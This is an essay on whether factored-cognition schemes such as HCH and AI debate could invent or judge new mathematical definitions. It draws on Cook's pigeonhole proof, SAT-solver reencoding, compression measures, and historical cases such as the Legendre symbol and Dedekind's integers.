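Yudkowsky asked how intelligent workers who start the day knowing only arithmetic, and can get as far as algebra by the end of it, could invent Hessian-free optimisation. This method trains neural networks using information about curvature without writing out the full table of second derivatives. He chose it because he saw no everyday metaphor that would explain it well enough for someone to use it. People can picture a second derivative as acceleration, but he thought that even if a similar picture existed for this method, someone without calculus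 would be very unlikely to come up with it.

Yudkowsky accepted that the workers could carry out the steps of a computer program that was intelligent in its own right. But then they would understand as little of it as the man in John Searle's Chinese room, who answers questions in Chinese by following rules without knowing the language. He called this arrangement a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". He wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90, each working for one day, would ever invent the wheel.

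Christiano agreed that his method can't do better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time. He didn't find this a strong objection, because he expected people to eventually converge on good enough answers even with only a short time each. He thought such a system could do things that seemed to him even harder than inventing the method in Yudkowsky's example. He traced the disagreement to whether people can divide up cognitive work, and hoped to settle it by finding simple tasks on which his and Yudkowsky's intuitions differed and running experiments. Neither of them had experimental results at that point.

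The example is about inventing a method, and judging the same method is much easier. Workers who know only arithmetic could follow written instructions to train one network with the method and another without it, then compare the errors. This would take an enormous number of workers, but none would need to know what a derivative is. The sceptic can reply that people can carry out an optimisation method without understanding it because it is a series of steps, while a definition has no steps to follow, so a mathematician has to see where it applies. Yudkowsky made a related argument in a comment on Zhu's FAQ that year. He argued that someone who can reason aloud about the game of Go but can't learn from playing it lacks something essential, because much of intelligence is thinking that never becomes verbal.

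For many tasks, though, a helper needs only a few facts about a new concept. On the chessboard, one helper can work out the colours of the two missing squares. Besides that result, the next helper needs to know only that every domino covers a black and a white square and that the full board has 32 of each, not how the colours depend on the row and column numbers. Harth calls this hiding complexity. It works when somebody has already found out which facts matter, but for a new definition that may not have happened yet.

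### Giving people more time

Yudkowsky granted that his objection would be weaker if each person had longer to work, as in a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano. But as he understood the plan, each person could work for only a day, because training an AI system on their work requires many examples, and there wouldn't be enough if each took a month to produce.

Harth has a rough model of how much a longer limit would help. He supposes that the better someone understands a problem, the more they learn from the next question they ask. If each answer adds a fixed fraction *c* to their progress, then after *t* questions their progress has grown by a factor of

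(1 + *c*)^*t*

For instance, suppose a node has time for 60 questions and gains 10% from each answer, because its helpers solve every question properly. Its progress grows by a factor of about 300. A person who thinks alone for a hundred years might gain only a thousandth as much per question, or 0.01%, but could get through a million questions, which multiplies their progress by about 10^43.

Nobody has measured *c*, and progress on a real problem can't keep compounding like this. But the model does explain why Harth thinks perfect helpers can't make up for a short time limit. It also led him to a prediction about experiments with strong HCH, in which people can return to the same helpers. He gave an 85% probability that Ought would fail to show people solving something like the hardest exercise in a textbook this way, if none of them knew the material and each had at most 30 minutes. Before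 writing the series, he would have said 50 to 60%. The newsletter's reviewer agreed that a small number of people wouldn't manage this without additional tricks, but didn't think such a failure would be much evidence against trees with billions of people.

The model is less discouraging about judging. Someone who receives a good definition gets the result of the proposer's questions and answers without having to repeat them all. A helper with a week might be able to learn one definition and try it out without learning the rest of the field. In that case, the longer limit would solve the learning problem without giving the helper an overview of the field.

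This approach works less well for a definition that rests on many others. If a concept presupposes ten more, and each takes half a week to learn, the helper needs more than a month before the test can start. For the most advanced concepts, learning what they presuppose means learning most of the field. If every helper in the tree had several years for this, the results would be reliable, but each helper would then have an overview of the field, and there would be little reason to divide up the work.

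### Finding an explanation and being shown one

Harth's formal model makes the difference between a tree and a debate more precise. It consists of a set of statements and a function that assigns each statement a positive number, its difficulty for a particular person. An explanation of a statement *s* is a list of statements *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ, followed by the statement that *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ together imply *s*. Anyone who disputes *s* must therefore dispute at least one of *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ or the statement that they imply *s*.

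In an idealised debate, the first debater gives an answer with an explanation, and the opponent keeps choosing which statement needs explaining next, until the judge has to check a single final statement. The judge's task is only as hard as checking that statement, however long the whole argument would be. Harth assumes the first debater can search through all possible explanations and choose the one that leads to the easiest final statement.

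A node in an HCH tree doesn't know the answer yet and has to search for an explanation. In one of Harth's exercises, a node can examine 100 explanations, drawn at random, and succeeds if it finds one whose statements have a total difficulty of at most 100. If 10,000 explanations exist and only one is that easy, the node has a 1% chance of finding it, while the debater always finds it. Harth compares the debater to a professor who chooses the clearest way to demonstrate a known result, and the node to a student trying to work it out. Many students who want to know if there are infinitely many primes wouldn't think to ask how to construct a new prime from any finite set of them, although this question leads directly to a proof. Harth concludes that dividing up thinking might succeed in debate and fail in HCH.

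A tree that receives a candidate definition is between these two positions. As in a debate, someone else has done the hardest part of the search, but the tree still has to work out how to use the definition on each problem and find an argument that those problems matter. If the proposer could also supply that argument and an opponent could attack it, the tree would need less of an overview. For example, the opponent might point to a neglected kind of board, and the judge would only have to check that people want to tile it.

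We can't tell from the model how difficult any of this is. When a reader asked Harth where definitions of new terms and concepts fit in, he answered that they aren't part of the model. He treats a statement as a claim with its full meaning, not as a string of words, and assumes that the first debater uses words consistently. Another reader had pointed out that a step in Harth's example used the letter *y*, which the debater had defined two levels up, so nobody could judge the step by itself. Harth acknowledged that statements late in a debate tend to be harder because they depend on more concepts. He added that the debater can often just claim that an object with certain properties exists, and explain how to construct it only if the opponent challenges the claim.

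One could extend the model by letting the difficulty of a statement depend on the vocabulary, so that a good definition makes many statements easier at once. But each difficulty is specific to a particular person and would change only after that person had learned the definition, so the extended model would need another term for the effort of learning it.

Harth later stressed that both arrangements contain an undivided step. In a debate, the judge must check the final statement. In an HCH tree, each node must combine its helpers' answers to solve its own problem. He suggests asking how quickly this step gets harder as the questions get harder. In a subtask test it hardly does, since adding up the time that helpers saved takes no more insight for an advanced theory than for a domino puzzle. The tree is most likely to fail at deciding which problems and packages to test, which does get harder.

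### What an overview consists of

Harth also questions whether anyone has an overview in the sense of seeing a whole field at once. In his view, individual understanding is built by factoring too. People can keep only a few things in mind, so they learn a complicated subject by splitting it into parts and remembering each part in simplified form. He thinks even a person who thought about a problem for a hundred years would constantly break it into smaller questions.

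This answers the crudest form of the sceptic's argument, because a tree doesn't need a kind of vision that mathematicians also lack. But a single person can keep changing how they split up the subject, and can use an insight without first putting it into words. Harth gives the example of an idealised debate, a concept that became central to his own series but probably started as a footnote. A helper who had written that footnote while working on a narrower question might have left it out of the answer, and nobody higher in the tree would have known it existed.

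Summaries have the same weakness. Suppose a field fills 10,000 pages, and each node condenses ten pages into one. After four levels, the top node has a single page about the whole field, and no node has read more than ten pages. If the same small trick appears on 300 of the original pages, most of the 1,000 bottom nodes never receive it, and the rest typically receive it only once or twice and cut it as a detail. A mathematician who had read everything might have noticed the repetition and named the trick, but the summary loses this kind of pattern, which is the kind that leads to new definitions.

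One of Harth's readers compared the pieces of knowledge in a person's mind to people who sit quietly through a meeting and speak up when something they know about comes up. In factored cognition, the reader said, each person instead presents a report and leaves the room, so anything they could have contributed later is lost.

A tree that is judging a definition can recover the 300 occurrences that the summaries left out. It already has a candidate definition, so it can assign a helper to each of the 10,000 pages and ask whether the page contains an instance and whether the definition would have shortened the argument there. Each helper needs only the candidate and one page. The person who invented the definition had to notice the pattern without knowing what to look for, so judging has a real advantage over generating. But the helpers can only search pages that somebody has already written,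 and finding 300 occurrences doesn't show how much the pages containing them matter.

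## What proof theory says about definitions that shorten proofs

For some problems, logicians can establish how much a definition shortens a proof. They prove a minimum length for any proof that doesn't use the definition, then give a much shorter proof that does. The best-known example is the pigeonhole principle: *n* + 1 pigeons do not fit into *n* holes if each needs its own.

### Resolution and the pigeons

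Resolution, the proof method that makes the chessboard puzzle so hard for programs, deals with variables that are either true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation, and a clause is a list of literals joined by "or". From two clauses C ∨ *x* and D ∨ ¬*x*, one may derive C ∨ D. To prove that a set of clauses is contradictory, one derives new clauses until reaching the empty clause, which has no literals and so can't be true.

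Let p(*i*, *j*) mean that pigeon *i* is in hole *j*. Two kinds of clause express the claim that the pigeons do fit:

- p(*i*, 1) ∨ … ∨ p(*i*, *n*) for each pigeon, meaning that it is in some hole
- ¬p(*i*, *j*) ∨ ¬p(*k*, *j*) for each hole and each pair of pigeons, meaning that they don't share the hole

With four pigeons and three holes, there are 12 variables, four clauses of the first kind and 18 of the second.

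Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the length of any resolution proof of the contradiction grows exponentially with *n*. Nordström and de Rezende (2023), in *Lecture 20*, take this to mean that resolution can't count. Cook and Pitassi (1990), in *A Feasibly Constructive Lower Bound for Resolution Proofs*, call Haken's bound only "superpolynomial", which fits if proof length is measured against the size of the clause set, since that size grows as *n*³.

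The bound matters in practice for SAT solvers, programs that look for truth values satisfying a set of clauses. According to *Towards the shortest DRAT proof of the Pigeonhole Principle* (Grosof, Zhang and Heule, 2022), leading solvers essentially search only for resolution proofs of the pigeonhole principle, so they need exponential time.

### Cook's definition

Extended resolution also allows new variables defined in terms of existing ones. Since such definitions are conservative, they can't create a contradiction. In 1976, Stephen Cook used them to reduce the pigeonhole proof to polynomial length, meaning that it grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. He defined

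q(*i*, *j*) := p(*i*, *j*) ∨ ( p(*i*, *n*) ∧ p(*n* + 1, *j*) )

for the first *n* pigeons and the first *n* − 1 holes. The idea is to take away the last pigeon and the last hole. If another pigeon was in that hole, it moves to the one that the last pigeon has left. So q(*i*, *j*) means that pigeon *i* is in hole *j* after the move.

With four pigeons and three holes, this adds six variables, for pigeons 1 to 3 and holes 1 and 2. Four clauses define each of them. For q(1,1) they are:

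- ¬q(1,1) ∨ p(1,1) ∨ p(1,3)
- ¬q(1,1) ∨ p(1,1) ∨ p(4,1)
- q(1,1) ∨ ¬p(1,1)
- q(1,1) ∨ ¬p(1,3) ∨ ¬p(4,1)

We can now derive that pigeon 1 still has a hole after the move.

1. Pigeon 1 started in some hole, so p(1,1) ∨ p(1,2) ∨ p(1,3). Two steps replace p(1,1) with q(1,1) and p(1,2) with q(1,2), which gives q(1,1) ∨ q(1,2) ∨ p(1,3).
2. Pigeon 4 started in some hole too, so p(4,1) ∨ p(4,2) ∨ p(4,3). Two steps with the definitions and one with the clause that pigeons 1 and 4 don't share hole 3 give q(1,1) ∨ q(1,2) ∨ ¬p(1,3).
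3. These results disagree only about p(1,3), so one more step gives q(1,1) ∨ q(1,2).

That makes six steps. It takes eight to show that two given pigeons don't share a given hole after the move. Doing the first for all three pigeons, and the second for all three pairs in both holes, takes 3 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 66 steps. The result is nine clauses about the q's with the same form as the original 22, but for three pigeons and two holes. A second round adds two variables and 16 steps, and leaves two pigeons with one hole. Two more steps lead to the empty clause, for a total of 84.

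The same method works for any *n*. The round that reduces *n* holes to *n* − 1 takes 4*n*³ − 6*n*² + 4*n* steps, and the whole proof takes *n*⁴ + *n*, not counting the clauses that define the variables. These counts agree with the growth rates that Grosof and colleagues give for Cook's proof. They combined his definition with new variables for groups of pigeons and reduced the number of clauses to about 2.5*n*³, though their proof format allows somewhat larger steps.

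How much the definition helps depends on what proofs can contain without it. Every line of a resolution proof must be a clause, while a line in a Frege system, which is closer to textbook logic, can be any combination of "and", "or" and "not". *Polynomial Size Proofs of the Propositional Pigeonhole Principle* (Buss, 1987) showed that Frege systems have polynomial-size proofs of the principle without any new names. So Cook's definition shortens proofs of the principle exponentially in resolution, but much less in a richer logic.

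### What a test after one round would find

One round turns the problem for *n* holes into the problem for *n* − 1. If a proof without definitions takes 2^(*cn*) steps, for some constant *c*, then the rest of the proof after one round takes 2^(*c*(*n* − 1)) steps. The round therefore saves at most a factor of 2^*c*, however large *n* is. The exponential gain comes only from using the whole series.

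For example, suppose that there are 40 holes and that *c* is 1 (a made-up value), so that every extra hole doubles the work.

| Rounds used before finishing without definitions | Total steps |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 trillion |
| 1 | 550 billion |
| 10 | 1.1 billion |
| 20 | 3.4 million |
| 39 (the whole series) | 2.6 million |

A helper with time for ten million steps fails whether it has zero, one or even ten rounds, so the subtask test records no benefit. On small problems, Cook's definition can misleadingly look harmful. With ten holes, the proof takes 1,024 steps without definitions and 10,010 with the whole series.

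This is an extreme case of definitions that only work together. For 40 holes, the series contains 21,320 new variables, and those in later rounds can't be stated without the earlier ones. A tree search over combinations from a list would never find the series.

But the variables all follow one pattern, so the proposer can send that pattern with the advice to keep repeating it. This suits an HCH tree very well. A helper with a problem about *n* holes carries out one round, then passes the problem about *n* − 1 holes and the same definition to another helper. The tree doesn't have to run the test, because one node can check that the round works for every *n*, and another can add up the work in all the rounds and see that it comes to *n*⁴ + *n*. Neither needs an overview of the proof. Someone still has to notice that each round leaves a smaller problem of the same kind, and a score that counts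 only the time saved doesn't record that.

### Checking a proof and looking for one

If the proposer sends a definition together with a short proof that uses it, the definition is easy to judge on that problem. Each step involves at most two earlier clauses, so a different node of the tree can check each step. Judging is harder when the proposer sends only the definition, because the tree must then determine whether the definition permits a short proof, and the obvious way to do that is to search for one.

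Atserias and Müller (2019), in *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard*, showed that unless P = NP, no method can find short resolution proofs in time at most a fixed power of *r* + *s*, where *r* is the size of the set of clauses and *s* is the length of its shortest proof. P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, which most computer scientists doubt.

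Their argument starts with a logic puzzle F. They write down clauses expressing the claim that F has a resolution refutation of a certain length. If F has a solution, a short proof shows that this claim is false. It checks line by line that the solution makes every line of the alleged refutation true, which is impossible because the last line is the empty clause, which can't be true. If F has no solution, every resolution proof against a modified version of the claim is extremely long, if one exists. The gap between the two cases can be as wide as roughly *r* steps versus 2^√*r*. A method that always found short proofs quickly would therefore reveal whether F has a solution.

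The theorem can be extended to cover new definitions. Joining each clause from the theorem to each clause of a large pigeonhole problem with "or" produces a set that can be refuted only by refuting both parts. This combined set has no short refutation without Cook's definitions, because the pigeonhole problem has none. Adding the definitions makes a short refutation possible exactly when F has a solution. So anyone who could always tell quickly whether Cook's definitions permit a short proof could also quickly tell whether F has a solution. In general, judging whether a definition helps with a particular problem is NP-hard, even for a famous definition.

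This result concerns only the worst case, and its clauses are contrived, so mathematicians' problems may be much easier. It doesn't support the idea that judging a definition needs an overview of the field, because a person with that overview faces the same search. It also doesn't affect an idealised tree of unlimited size, which could try every proof up to a given length. The theorem doesn't rule out a method that finds short proofs in some stronger system whenever short resolution proofs exist. Atserias and Müller call finding better evidence on this the main problem left open. For Extended Frege, a system that allows definitions, they cite an earlier result that finding short proofs is hard if the RSA encryption scheme is secure.

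In a real tree, a success is therefore more informative than a failure, as it is in tests of packages of definitions. This is because one short proof settles the question, which would still be open after a million failed searches.

### Accepting a definition that pays for itself at once

SAT solvers avoid this search with a much cruder test. Bounded variable addition, which Norbert Manthey and colleagues introduced in 2012, adds a new variable only if that immediately shrinks the set of clauses.

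Stating that at most one of ten pigeons is in a certain hole takes 45 clauses, one for each pair. If we divide the pigeons into two groups of five, 25 of these clauses cover pairs from different groups. Let *x* mean that no pigeon from the first group is in the hole. We need five clauses to state that if *x* is true, each pigeon in the first group is not in the hole, and five more to state that if any pigeon in the second group is in the hole, *x* is true. These ten clauses replace the 25.

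In general, the program looks for a grid, meaning *a* literals and *b* partial clauses such that every combination of the two is already in the set. It replaces the *ab* combinations with *a* + *b* clauses and accepts the new variable if

*ab* > *a* + *b* + 1

where the 1 is for the variable itself. New variables can then be part of later grids, as *Asymptotically Smaller Encodings for Graph Problems and Scheduling* (2025) points out, so definitions can build on each other. But each must pay for itself when the program adds it. Cook's variables would all fail, because each one adds four clauses and removes none.

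The test still works well in practice. Haberlandt, Green and Heule (2023), in *Effective Auxiliary Variables via Structured Reencoding*, ran a solver on 29,402 benchmark problems with a limit of 5,000 seconds each. It solved 21,602 without bounded variable addition and 22,140 with it, an increase of 2.5%. The average time fell by about 20%, from 1,078 to 867 seconds, counting each unsolved problem as 10,000 seconds and excluding those that no version solved. The gains were much larger for some families, including pigeonhole problems, where definitions other than Cook's do pass the test.

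Another experiment by Haberlandt and colleagues shows that definitions that score equally on the test can lead to very different solving times. The problem was to colour a grid with colours numbered 1 to 10 so that two cells of colour *c* are always more than *c* steps apart. The solver took 591 seconds on the original 10,688 clauses. The researchers then let the program add a single variable. Many candidates were tied, since each would reduce the set to 9,819 clauses. The solver took 106 seconds when the program broke ties by the original order of the cells, and 429 seconds, about four times as long, when it broke them at random.

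The better variable stood for a cluster of neighbouring cells. Neighbours can't be identified from the clauses for colour 10, which rule out almost every pair of cells, but they can be identified from the clauses for other colours. Haberlandt and colleagues recovered some of this information by counting the three-link chains between two variables, where a link is a clause that contains both of the variables it joins. Using this count to break ties brought the time down to 213 seconds, even after they had shuffled the variables. Finding the better variable was therefore partly a matter of counting, which a tree can divide up, although it had seemed to require seeing the whole grid. An earlier team had gone further by recognising what the program's variables stood for and designing a better encoding around them by hand.

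A smaller set of clauses isn't always easier to solve. Haberlandt and colleagues found problems that took longer to solve after shrinking to less than a tenth of their original size.

Theoretical results are also mixed. *On Compiling DNNFs without Determinism* (2017) describes a family of problems in which the variables can be entangled to any degree, but two well-chosen additions leave a structure that is almost a tree. But Przybocki, Subercaseaux and Heule (2026), in *Automated Reencoding Meets Graph Theory*, proved that the method can't express "at most one of these *n* variables is true" in fewer than 3*n* − 6 clauses, whatever rule it uses to choose among candidates. A known encoding with other new variables needs only slightly more than 2*n*. For a thousand variables, that is 2,994 clauses against a little over 2,000. A method that requires every new definition to shrink the formula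 therefore can't reach some good sets of definitions.

### Compression as a general measure

The same arithmetic applies to ordinary definitions. If an expression *a* symbols long occurs *b* times in a text, replacing it with a one-symbol name removes *ab* symbols and adds *a* + *b* + 1, counting the *b* names and the definition. Bengio and Whitammer (2024) remark in *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician* that a new symbol is useful if it is used more than once. That is roughly right, though an expression that occurs only twice must be at least four symbols long for the definition to shorten the text.

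They suggest a more ambitious measure for theorems. A theorem is useful if adding it to the known ones gives a better summary of everything provable. A good summary is a short list of theorems from which many provable statements can be reached within, say, *k* steps. If this worked for definitions, it would answer the sceptic's main objection, because the measure would cover all provable statements and nobody would have to choose the test problems.

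Bengio and Whitammer accept that calculating this directly takes too much computation. They propose looking instead at how, and how often, people use a theorem, which is only possible in hindsight. Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compression is all you need* that most of formal mathematics can't be compressed. For a typical large set of contradictory clauses, for instance, researchers believe that the shortest proof amounts to checking every case and that no definitions would shorten it. A test set drawn evenly from everything provable would therefore give almost every definition a score near zero, however much computing power was available. Telling good definitions from bad requires giving more weight to the mathematics that people care about.

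Aksenov and colleagues think this part of mathematics is the part that definitions compress well. In their model, a definition is a name for a string of basic symbols. If the order of symbols doesn't matter, a few names can shorten strings greatly. Writing 999 as a sum of ones takes 999 symbols, but with names for ten and a hundred, no number up to 999 takes more than 27. Naming each further power of ten multiplies the range by ten and adds at most nine symbols. If the order does matter, there are too many strings for a few names to shorten them all this much. Aksenov and colleagues proved that if the number of names of each length grows only as a fixed power of that length, the names can't shorten all long strings by more than a constant factor.

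They compared the model with MathLib, a library of mathematics in the computer language Lean, using about 464,000 entries. The wrapped length of an entry is its length as written. Its unwrapped length is the number of basic symbols left after repeatedly replacing names with their definitions until no names remain. Its depth is the longest chain of names beneath it. The median wrapped length stayed between about 50 and 120 tokens at nearly all depths, while the median unwrapped length roughly doubled with each level. The longest entry unwraps to about 10^104 symbols. This fits the model in which a few names can greatly shorten what has to be written.

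Cook's variables behave similarly. Each definition mentions only three earlier variables, but writing out a variable from round 39 in terms of the original p's takes 3^39 occurrences of them, or about 4 × 10^18. So no tree could check this proof by first rewriting it in the original variables.

These findings describe a library as a whole. To score single entries, Aksenov and colleagues propose dividing the unwrapped length by the wrapped length. This ratio doesn't separate good definitions from bad ones, because the unwrapped length of any entry that mentions a deep concept includes that concept's enormous unwrapped length. One of their examples is an abbreviation with a wrapped length of 7 and an unwrapped length of 10^48, and a pointless variant of a deep concept would score just as well.

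Another of their scores divides the length of a proof by the length of the statement, so short statements with long proofs rank highly. They explain how to game it using the statement that a formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than *k* symbols. Any proof of this within the system has length at least about √*k*, but a few symbols can specify an astronomically large *k*. Endlessly many theorems therefore have huge scores, and few of them would interest anyone.

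Aksenov and colleagues propose a remedy adapted from PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. An imaginary reader moves repeatedly between entries, either by following a reference or by making a random jump that favors entries with high compression scores. An entry's rank is the share of time the reader spends there, so entries that support a lot of other valuable work rank highly. But nothing refers to a new definition yet, so the reader can reach it only by jumping, and its rank depends entirely on the compression scores, which are easy to game. Aksenov and colleagues add that nobody has yet systematically compared such measures with people's judgments of what is interesting.

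A better measure for a tree to use is how much shorter the rest of the library becomes when it can use the candidate. Aksenov and colleagues mention the similar idea of finding the set of names, of a given size, that minimizes the total wrapped length. Searching through all such sets takes a lot of computation, but the work of scoring one candidate can be divided among many helpers with a page each, like the search for the 300 occurrences of a trick.

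However, replacing repeated passages only shortens existing proofs. Cook's definition makes a different proof possible, rather than abbreviating something that recurs in the long resolution proofs. Helpers who looked for places to substitute it in those proofs would report that it saves nothing.

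## Definitions whose worth took decades to establish

Unlike Cook's definition, most definitions mathematicians use come without a proof of how much work they save, but historians have recorded how people used some of them. For each of these, we can ask which problems were available when the definition was new, how it would have scored in a subtask test on those problems, and how that score compares with what mathematicians think of the definition now.

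### The Legendre symbol

Two whole numbers are congruent modulo *p* if they leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36 leave the remainders 1, 4, 2, 2, 4 and 1 when divided by 7. So 1, 2 and 4 are squares modulo 7, while 3, 5 and 6 are not.

The law of quadratic reciprocity connects squares modulo one prime with squares modulo another. For two different odd primes *p* and *q*:

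- If at least one of them leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, then *p* is a square modulo *q* exactly when *q* is a square modulo *p*.
- If both leave remainder 3, then *p* is a square modulo *q* exactly when *q* is not a square modulo *p*.

Leonhard Euler conjectured the law from examples, and Carl Friedrich Gauss proved it decades later. In 1798, while trying to prove it himself, Adrien-Marie Legendre introduced a symbol that looks like a fraction in brackets but isn't one. For an odd prime *p*,

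(*n*/*p*) = 1 if *n* is a square modulo *p* and *p* does not divide *n*
(*n*/*p*) = −1 if *n* is not a square modulo *p*
(*n*/*p*) = 0 if *p* divides *n*

The law then fits on one line:

(*p*/*q*)(*q*/*p*) = (−1)^((*p* − 1)(*q* − 1)/4)

Tappenden admits that this looks like a trick at first, because the cases seem to have moved from the theorem into the definition. A worthless definition can do the same. For example, we could call two odd primes "matched" if they satisfy whichever of the two bullet points applies to them. The law then becomes "any two different odd primes are matched", which is even shorter than Legendre's version. But the word has no other use, and any proof of the law has to replace it with its definition immediately. A test based only on the length of the statement would rank "matched" above the Legendre symbol.

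A test set from 1798 could have included calculations, such as whether 55 is a square modulo 1009. A helper without the law might square every number from 1 to 504 and find that none of the remainders is 55. With the symbol, the law, and the product rule (*mn*/*p*) = (*m*/*p*)(*n*/*p*), the helper can write

(55/1009) = (5/1009)(11/1009) = (1009/5)(1009/11) = (4/5)(8/11) = 1 × (−1) = −1

So 55 is not a square modulo 1009. Most of this saving comes from the law, though, which was still a conjecture. A helper who knew the law and the product rule in words could do the same calculation with a bit more writing, so the symbol itself would have received a small positive score.

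The Legendre symbol is more useful in proofs. Gauss's first proof of quadratic reciprocity, published in 1801, needs nothing more advanced than mathematical induction but goes through eight cases. In 1854, Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet used a slight generalisation of the symbol to reduce the eight cases to two. A tree could have started looking for this improvement in 1801, as soon as there was a proof to rewrite. But mathematicians took half a century to find it and had to modify the symbol first, so a helper with an hour would probably have missed it.

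The symbol can also be defined without a list of cases. Legendre originally defined it as the remainder when *n* raised to the power (*p* − 1)/2 is divided by *p*, counting *p* − 1 as −1. For *p* = 7, 2³ = 8 gives 1, and 3³ = 27 gives −1. The product rule follows immediately from this definition.

The Legendre symbol is the only function of this kind, apart from the one that is 1 at every *n* not divisible by *p*. Suppose *f*(*n*) depends only on the remainder of *n* modulo *p*, satisfies the product rule, and is 1 or −1 when *p* does not divide *n*. Among these *n*, *f* is 1 at every square, because *f*(*x*²) = *f*(*x*)². If *f* were also 1 at one non-square, it would be 1 at all of them, since each non-square is congruent to any other multiplied by a square. Otherwise *f* is −1 at every non-square, which makes it the Legendre symbol.

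A single node could check that argument. Tappenden lists properties like these among the signs of a well-behaved function, but says mathematicians learned from experience to trust these signs. Gordon College's *Introducing the Legendre Symbol* quotes an article that credits Legendre with making the idea an object of study in its own right. People could only learn what such functions were good for by studying them.

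The strongest reason for valuing the Legendre symbol came much later. In 1900, David Hilbert put the most general law of reciprocity ninth on his list of central problems. The accepted answer is Emil Artin's reciprocity law of 1927, which is centered on the Artin symbol, and the Legendre symbol is a special case of that symbol.

The numbers *a* + *b*√5, where *a* and *b* are fractions, form a field, meaning that one can add, subtract, multiply and divide them. Only two symmetries of this field respect its arithmetic. One leaves every number alone, and the other swaps √5 with −√5. The Artin symbol assigns one of these symmetries to each prime *p* other than 2 and 5, by looking at what happens when √5 is raised to the power *p*:

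(√5)^*p* = 5^((*p* − 1)/2) × √5

By Legendre's formula, the factor in front of √5 is congruent to (5/*p*). So if 5 is a square modulo *p*, the Artin symbol of *p* is the symmetry that changes nothing, and otherwise it is the swap. Legendre's 1 and −1 label these two symmetries. Other fields have more symmetries, so the Artin symbol can take more values there.

Nobody could have put any of this in a test set in 1798. The symbol would have passed a subtask test because it saved some writing, and it would have ranked alongside many other handy abbreviations. That result would have been right, but by such a small margin that a helper who found the notation confusing could have reversed it.

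### Two definitions of a prime number

In school, a prime is usually defined as a number other than 1 whose only divisors are 1 and itself. Under another definition, a number other than 1 is prime if, whenever it divides a product, it divides at least one of the factors. By this definition, 6 isn't prime, because it divides 4 × 9 but divides neither 4 nor 9. Among the positive whole numbers, both definitions give the same primes (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on).

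A subtask test might still find that the definitions take different amounts of work to use. A helper who wants to show that 91 isn't prime can try 2, 3, 5 and 7 as divisors, which is easier than looking for a suitable product. The product definition is better for proving that a number has only one factorisation into primes. But once someone has proved that the definitions agree, a helper can cite that result to switch between them, so the test would find little difference between them.

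The tie breaks in larger number systems. Z[√−5] consists of the numbers *a* + *b*√−5, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers, positive, negative or zero. In this system,

6 = 2 × 3 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5)

Each number *a* + *b*√−5 has a size, *a*² + 5*b*². The size of a product is the product of the sizes, and 2 has size 4, so a proper factor of 2 would have size 2. No number in the system has that size, so 2 has no proper factors (ignoring changes of sign) and is still prime by the school definition. But 2 divides (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5) without dividing either factor, so it is not prime by the product definition. Number theorists now use "prime" for the product property and "irreducible" for the other. According to Tappenden, they do so because the most significant facts about primes turned out to depend on the product property.

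One node could check all of this in a few minutes if someone told it to look at Z[√−5], but finding a reason to look there is hard. Gauss went beyond the whole numbers because he wanted a law for fourth powers like the one for squares. Tappenden cites the mathematician André Weil's observation that Gauss couldn't even have conjectured the right law without a larger system. That system was Z[*i*], the numbers *a* + *bi* with *i* = √−1. Factorisation is unique there too, so following Gauss and adding Z[*i*] to a tree's test set would still have produced no number on which the two definitions differ.

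### Which numbers count as integers

In a field, every nonzero number divides all the others, so the idea of a prime is useless until someone decides which numbers count as the field's integers. For a field built by adding a number α to the rational numbers, the obvious choice is Z[α], the numbers you can make from α and the whole numbers by adding, subtracting and multiplying. Gauss and Ernst Kummer used Z[α], which Tappenden says happened to work in the cases they studied.

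It goes wrong for √−3. In Z[√−3],

4 = 2 × 2 = (1 + √−3)(1 − √−3)

and none of these factors can be split further. But the trouble disappears if we also admit ω = (1 + √−3)/2. The factors on the right become 2ω and 2(1 − ω), and ω(1 − ω) = 1, so the new factorisation differs from 2 × 2 only in the way that (−2) × (−2) does. In the larger system Z[ω], every number has a unique factorisation in this sense.

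In 1871, Richard Dedekind gave the definition that mathematicians still use. A number in the field is an integer if it solves an equation with whole-number coefficients whose highest power has coefficient 1. The number ω is an integer because ω² − ω + 1 = 0, but (1 + √−5)/2 is not, because its equation, *x*² − *x* + 3/2 = 0, has a fractional coefficient.

On Gauss's and Kummer's cases, Dedekind's definition gives the same numbers as Z[α], so a test on those cases would not have distinguished the two. Those cases weren't typical. In the fields made by adding √*d* to the rational numbers, where no square larger than 1 divides *d*, Dedekind's integers include numbers outside Z[√*d*] whenever *d* leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. This happens about a third of the time, so ten such fields chosen at random would have about a 98% chance of including at least one. A broader test set would therefore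 have revealed the difference, and assembling it would not have required an overview.

A node could have rejected "the integers are Z[α]" as a general rule with an even easier check of whether it gives exactly one answer for each field. It doesn't, because adding √−3 to the rational numbers produces the same field as adding ω, but Z[√−3] and Z[ω] are different. Gauss and Kummer only needed the definition for particular fields, so they had no reason to check.

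Judging the replacement is harder. Suppose the tree scores each candidate by whether it makes factorisation unique. Dedekind's definition does so in Q(√−3) but changes nothing in Q(√−5), where his integers are just Z[√−5]. An absurd rival that counts every number in the field as an integer removes the problem in both cases, because it leaves no primes.

Dedekind's definition shows its full value only when combined with another of his concepts, the ideal. An ideal is a set of numbers, such as all the multiples of 2, that contains the sum of any two of its members and every multiple of each member. With Dedekind's integers, every ideal except the one containing only zero has a unique factorisation into prime ideals, even in Z[√−5]. This fails in Z[√−3]. A tree that tested the two definitions separately would have undervalued both, just as it would reject the row and column colourings of the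 chessboard.

### Cayley's groups of 1854

In modern terms, a group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third. The rule must be associative, so that (*ab*)*c* = *a*(*bc*), and the set must have a neutral element and, for every element, an inverse that undoes it. In the mid-nineteenth century, mathematicians knew groups as collections of permutations, or ways of rearranging a list. Arthur Cayley tried to define them more generally in 1854. He called a set of distinct symbols, including 1, a group if the product of any two of them, or of any one with itself, belongs to the set.

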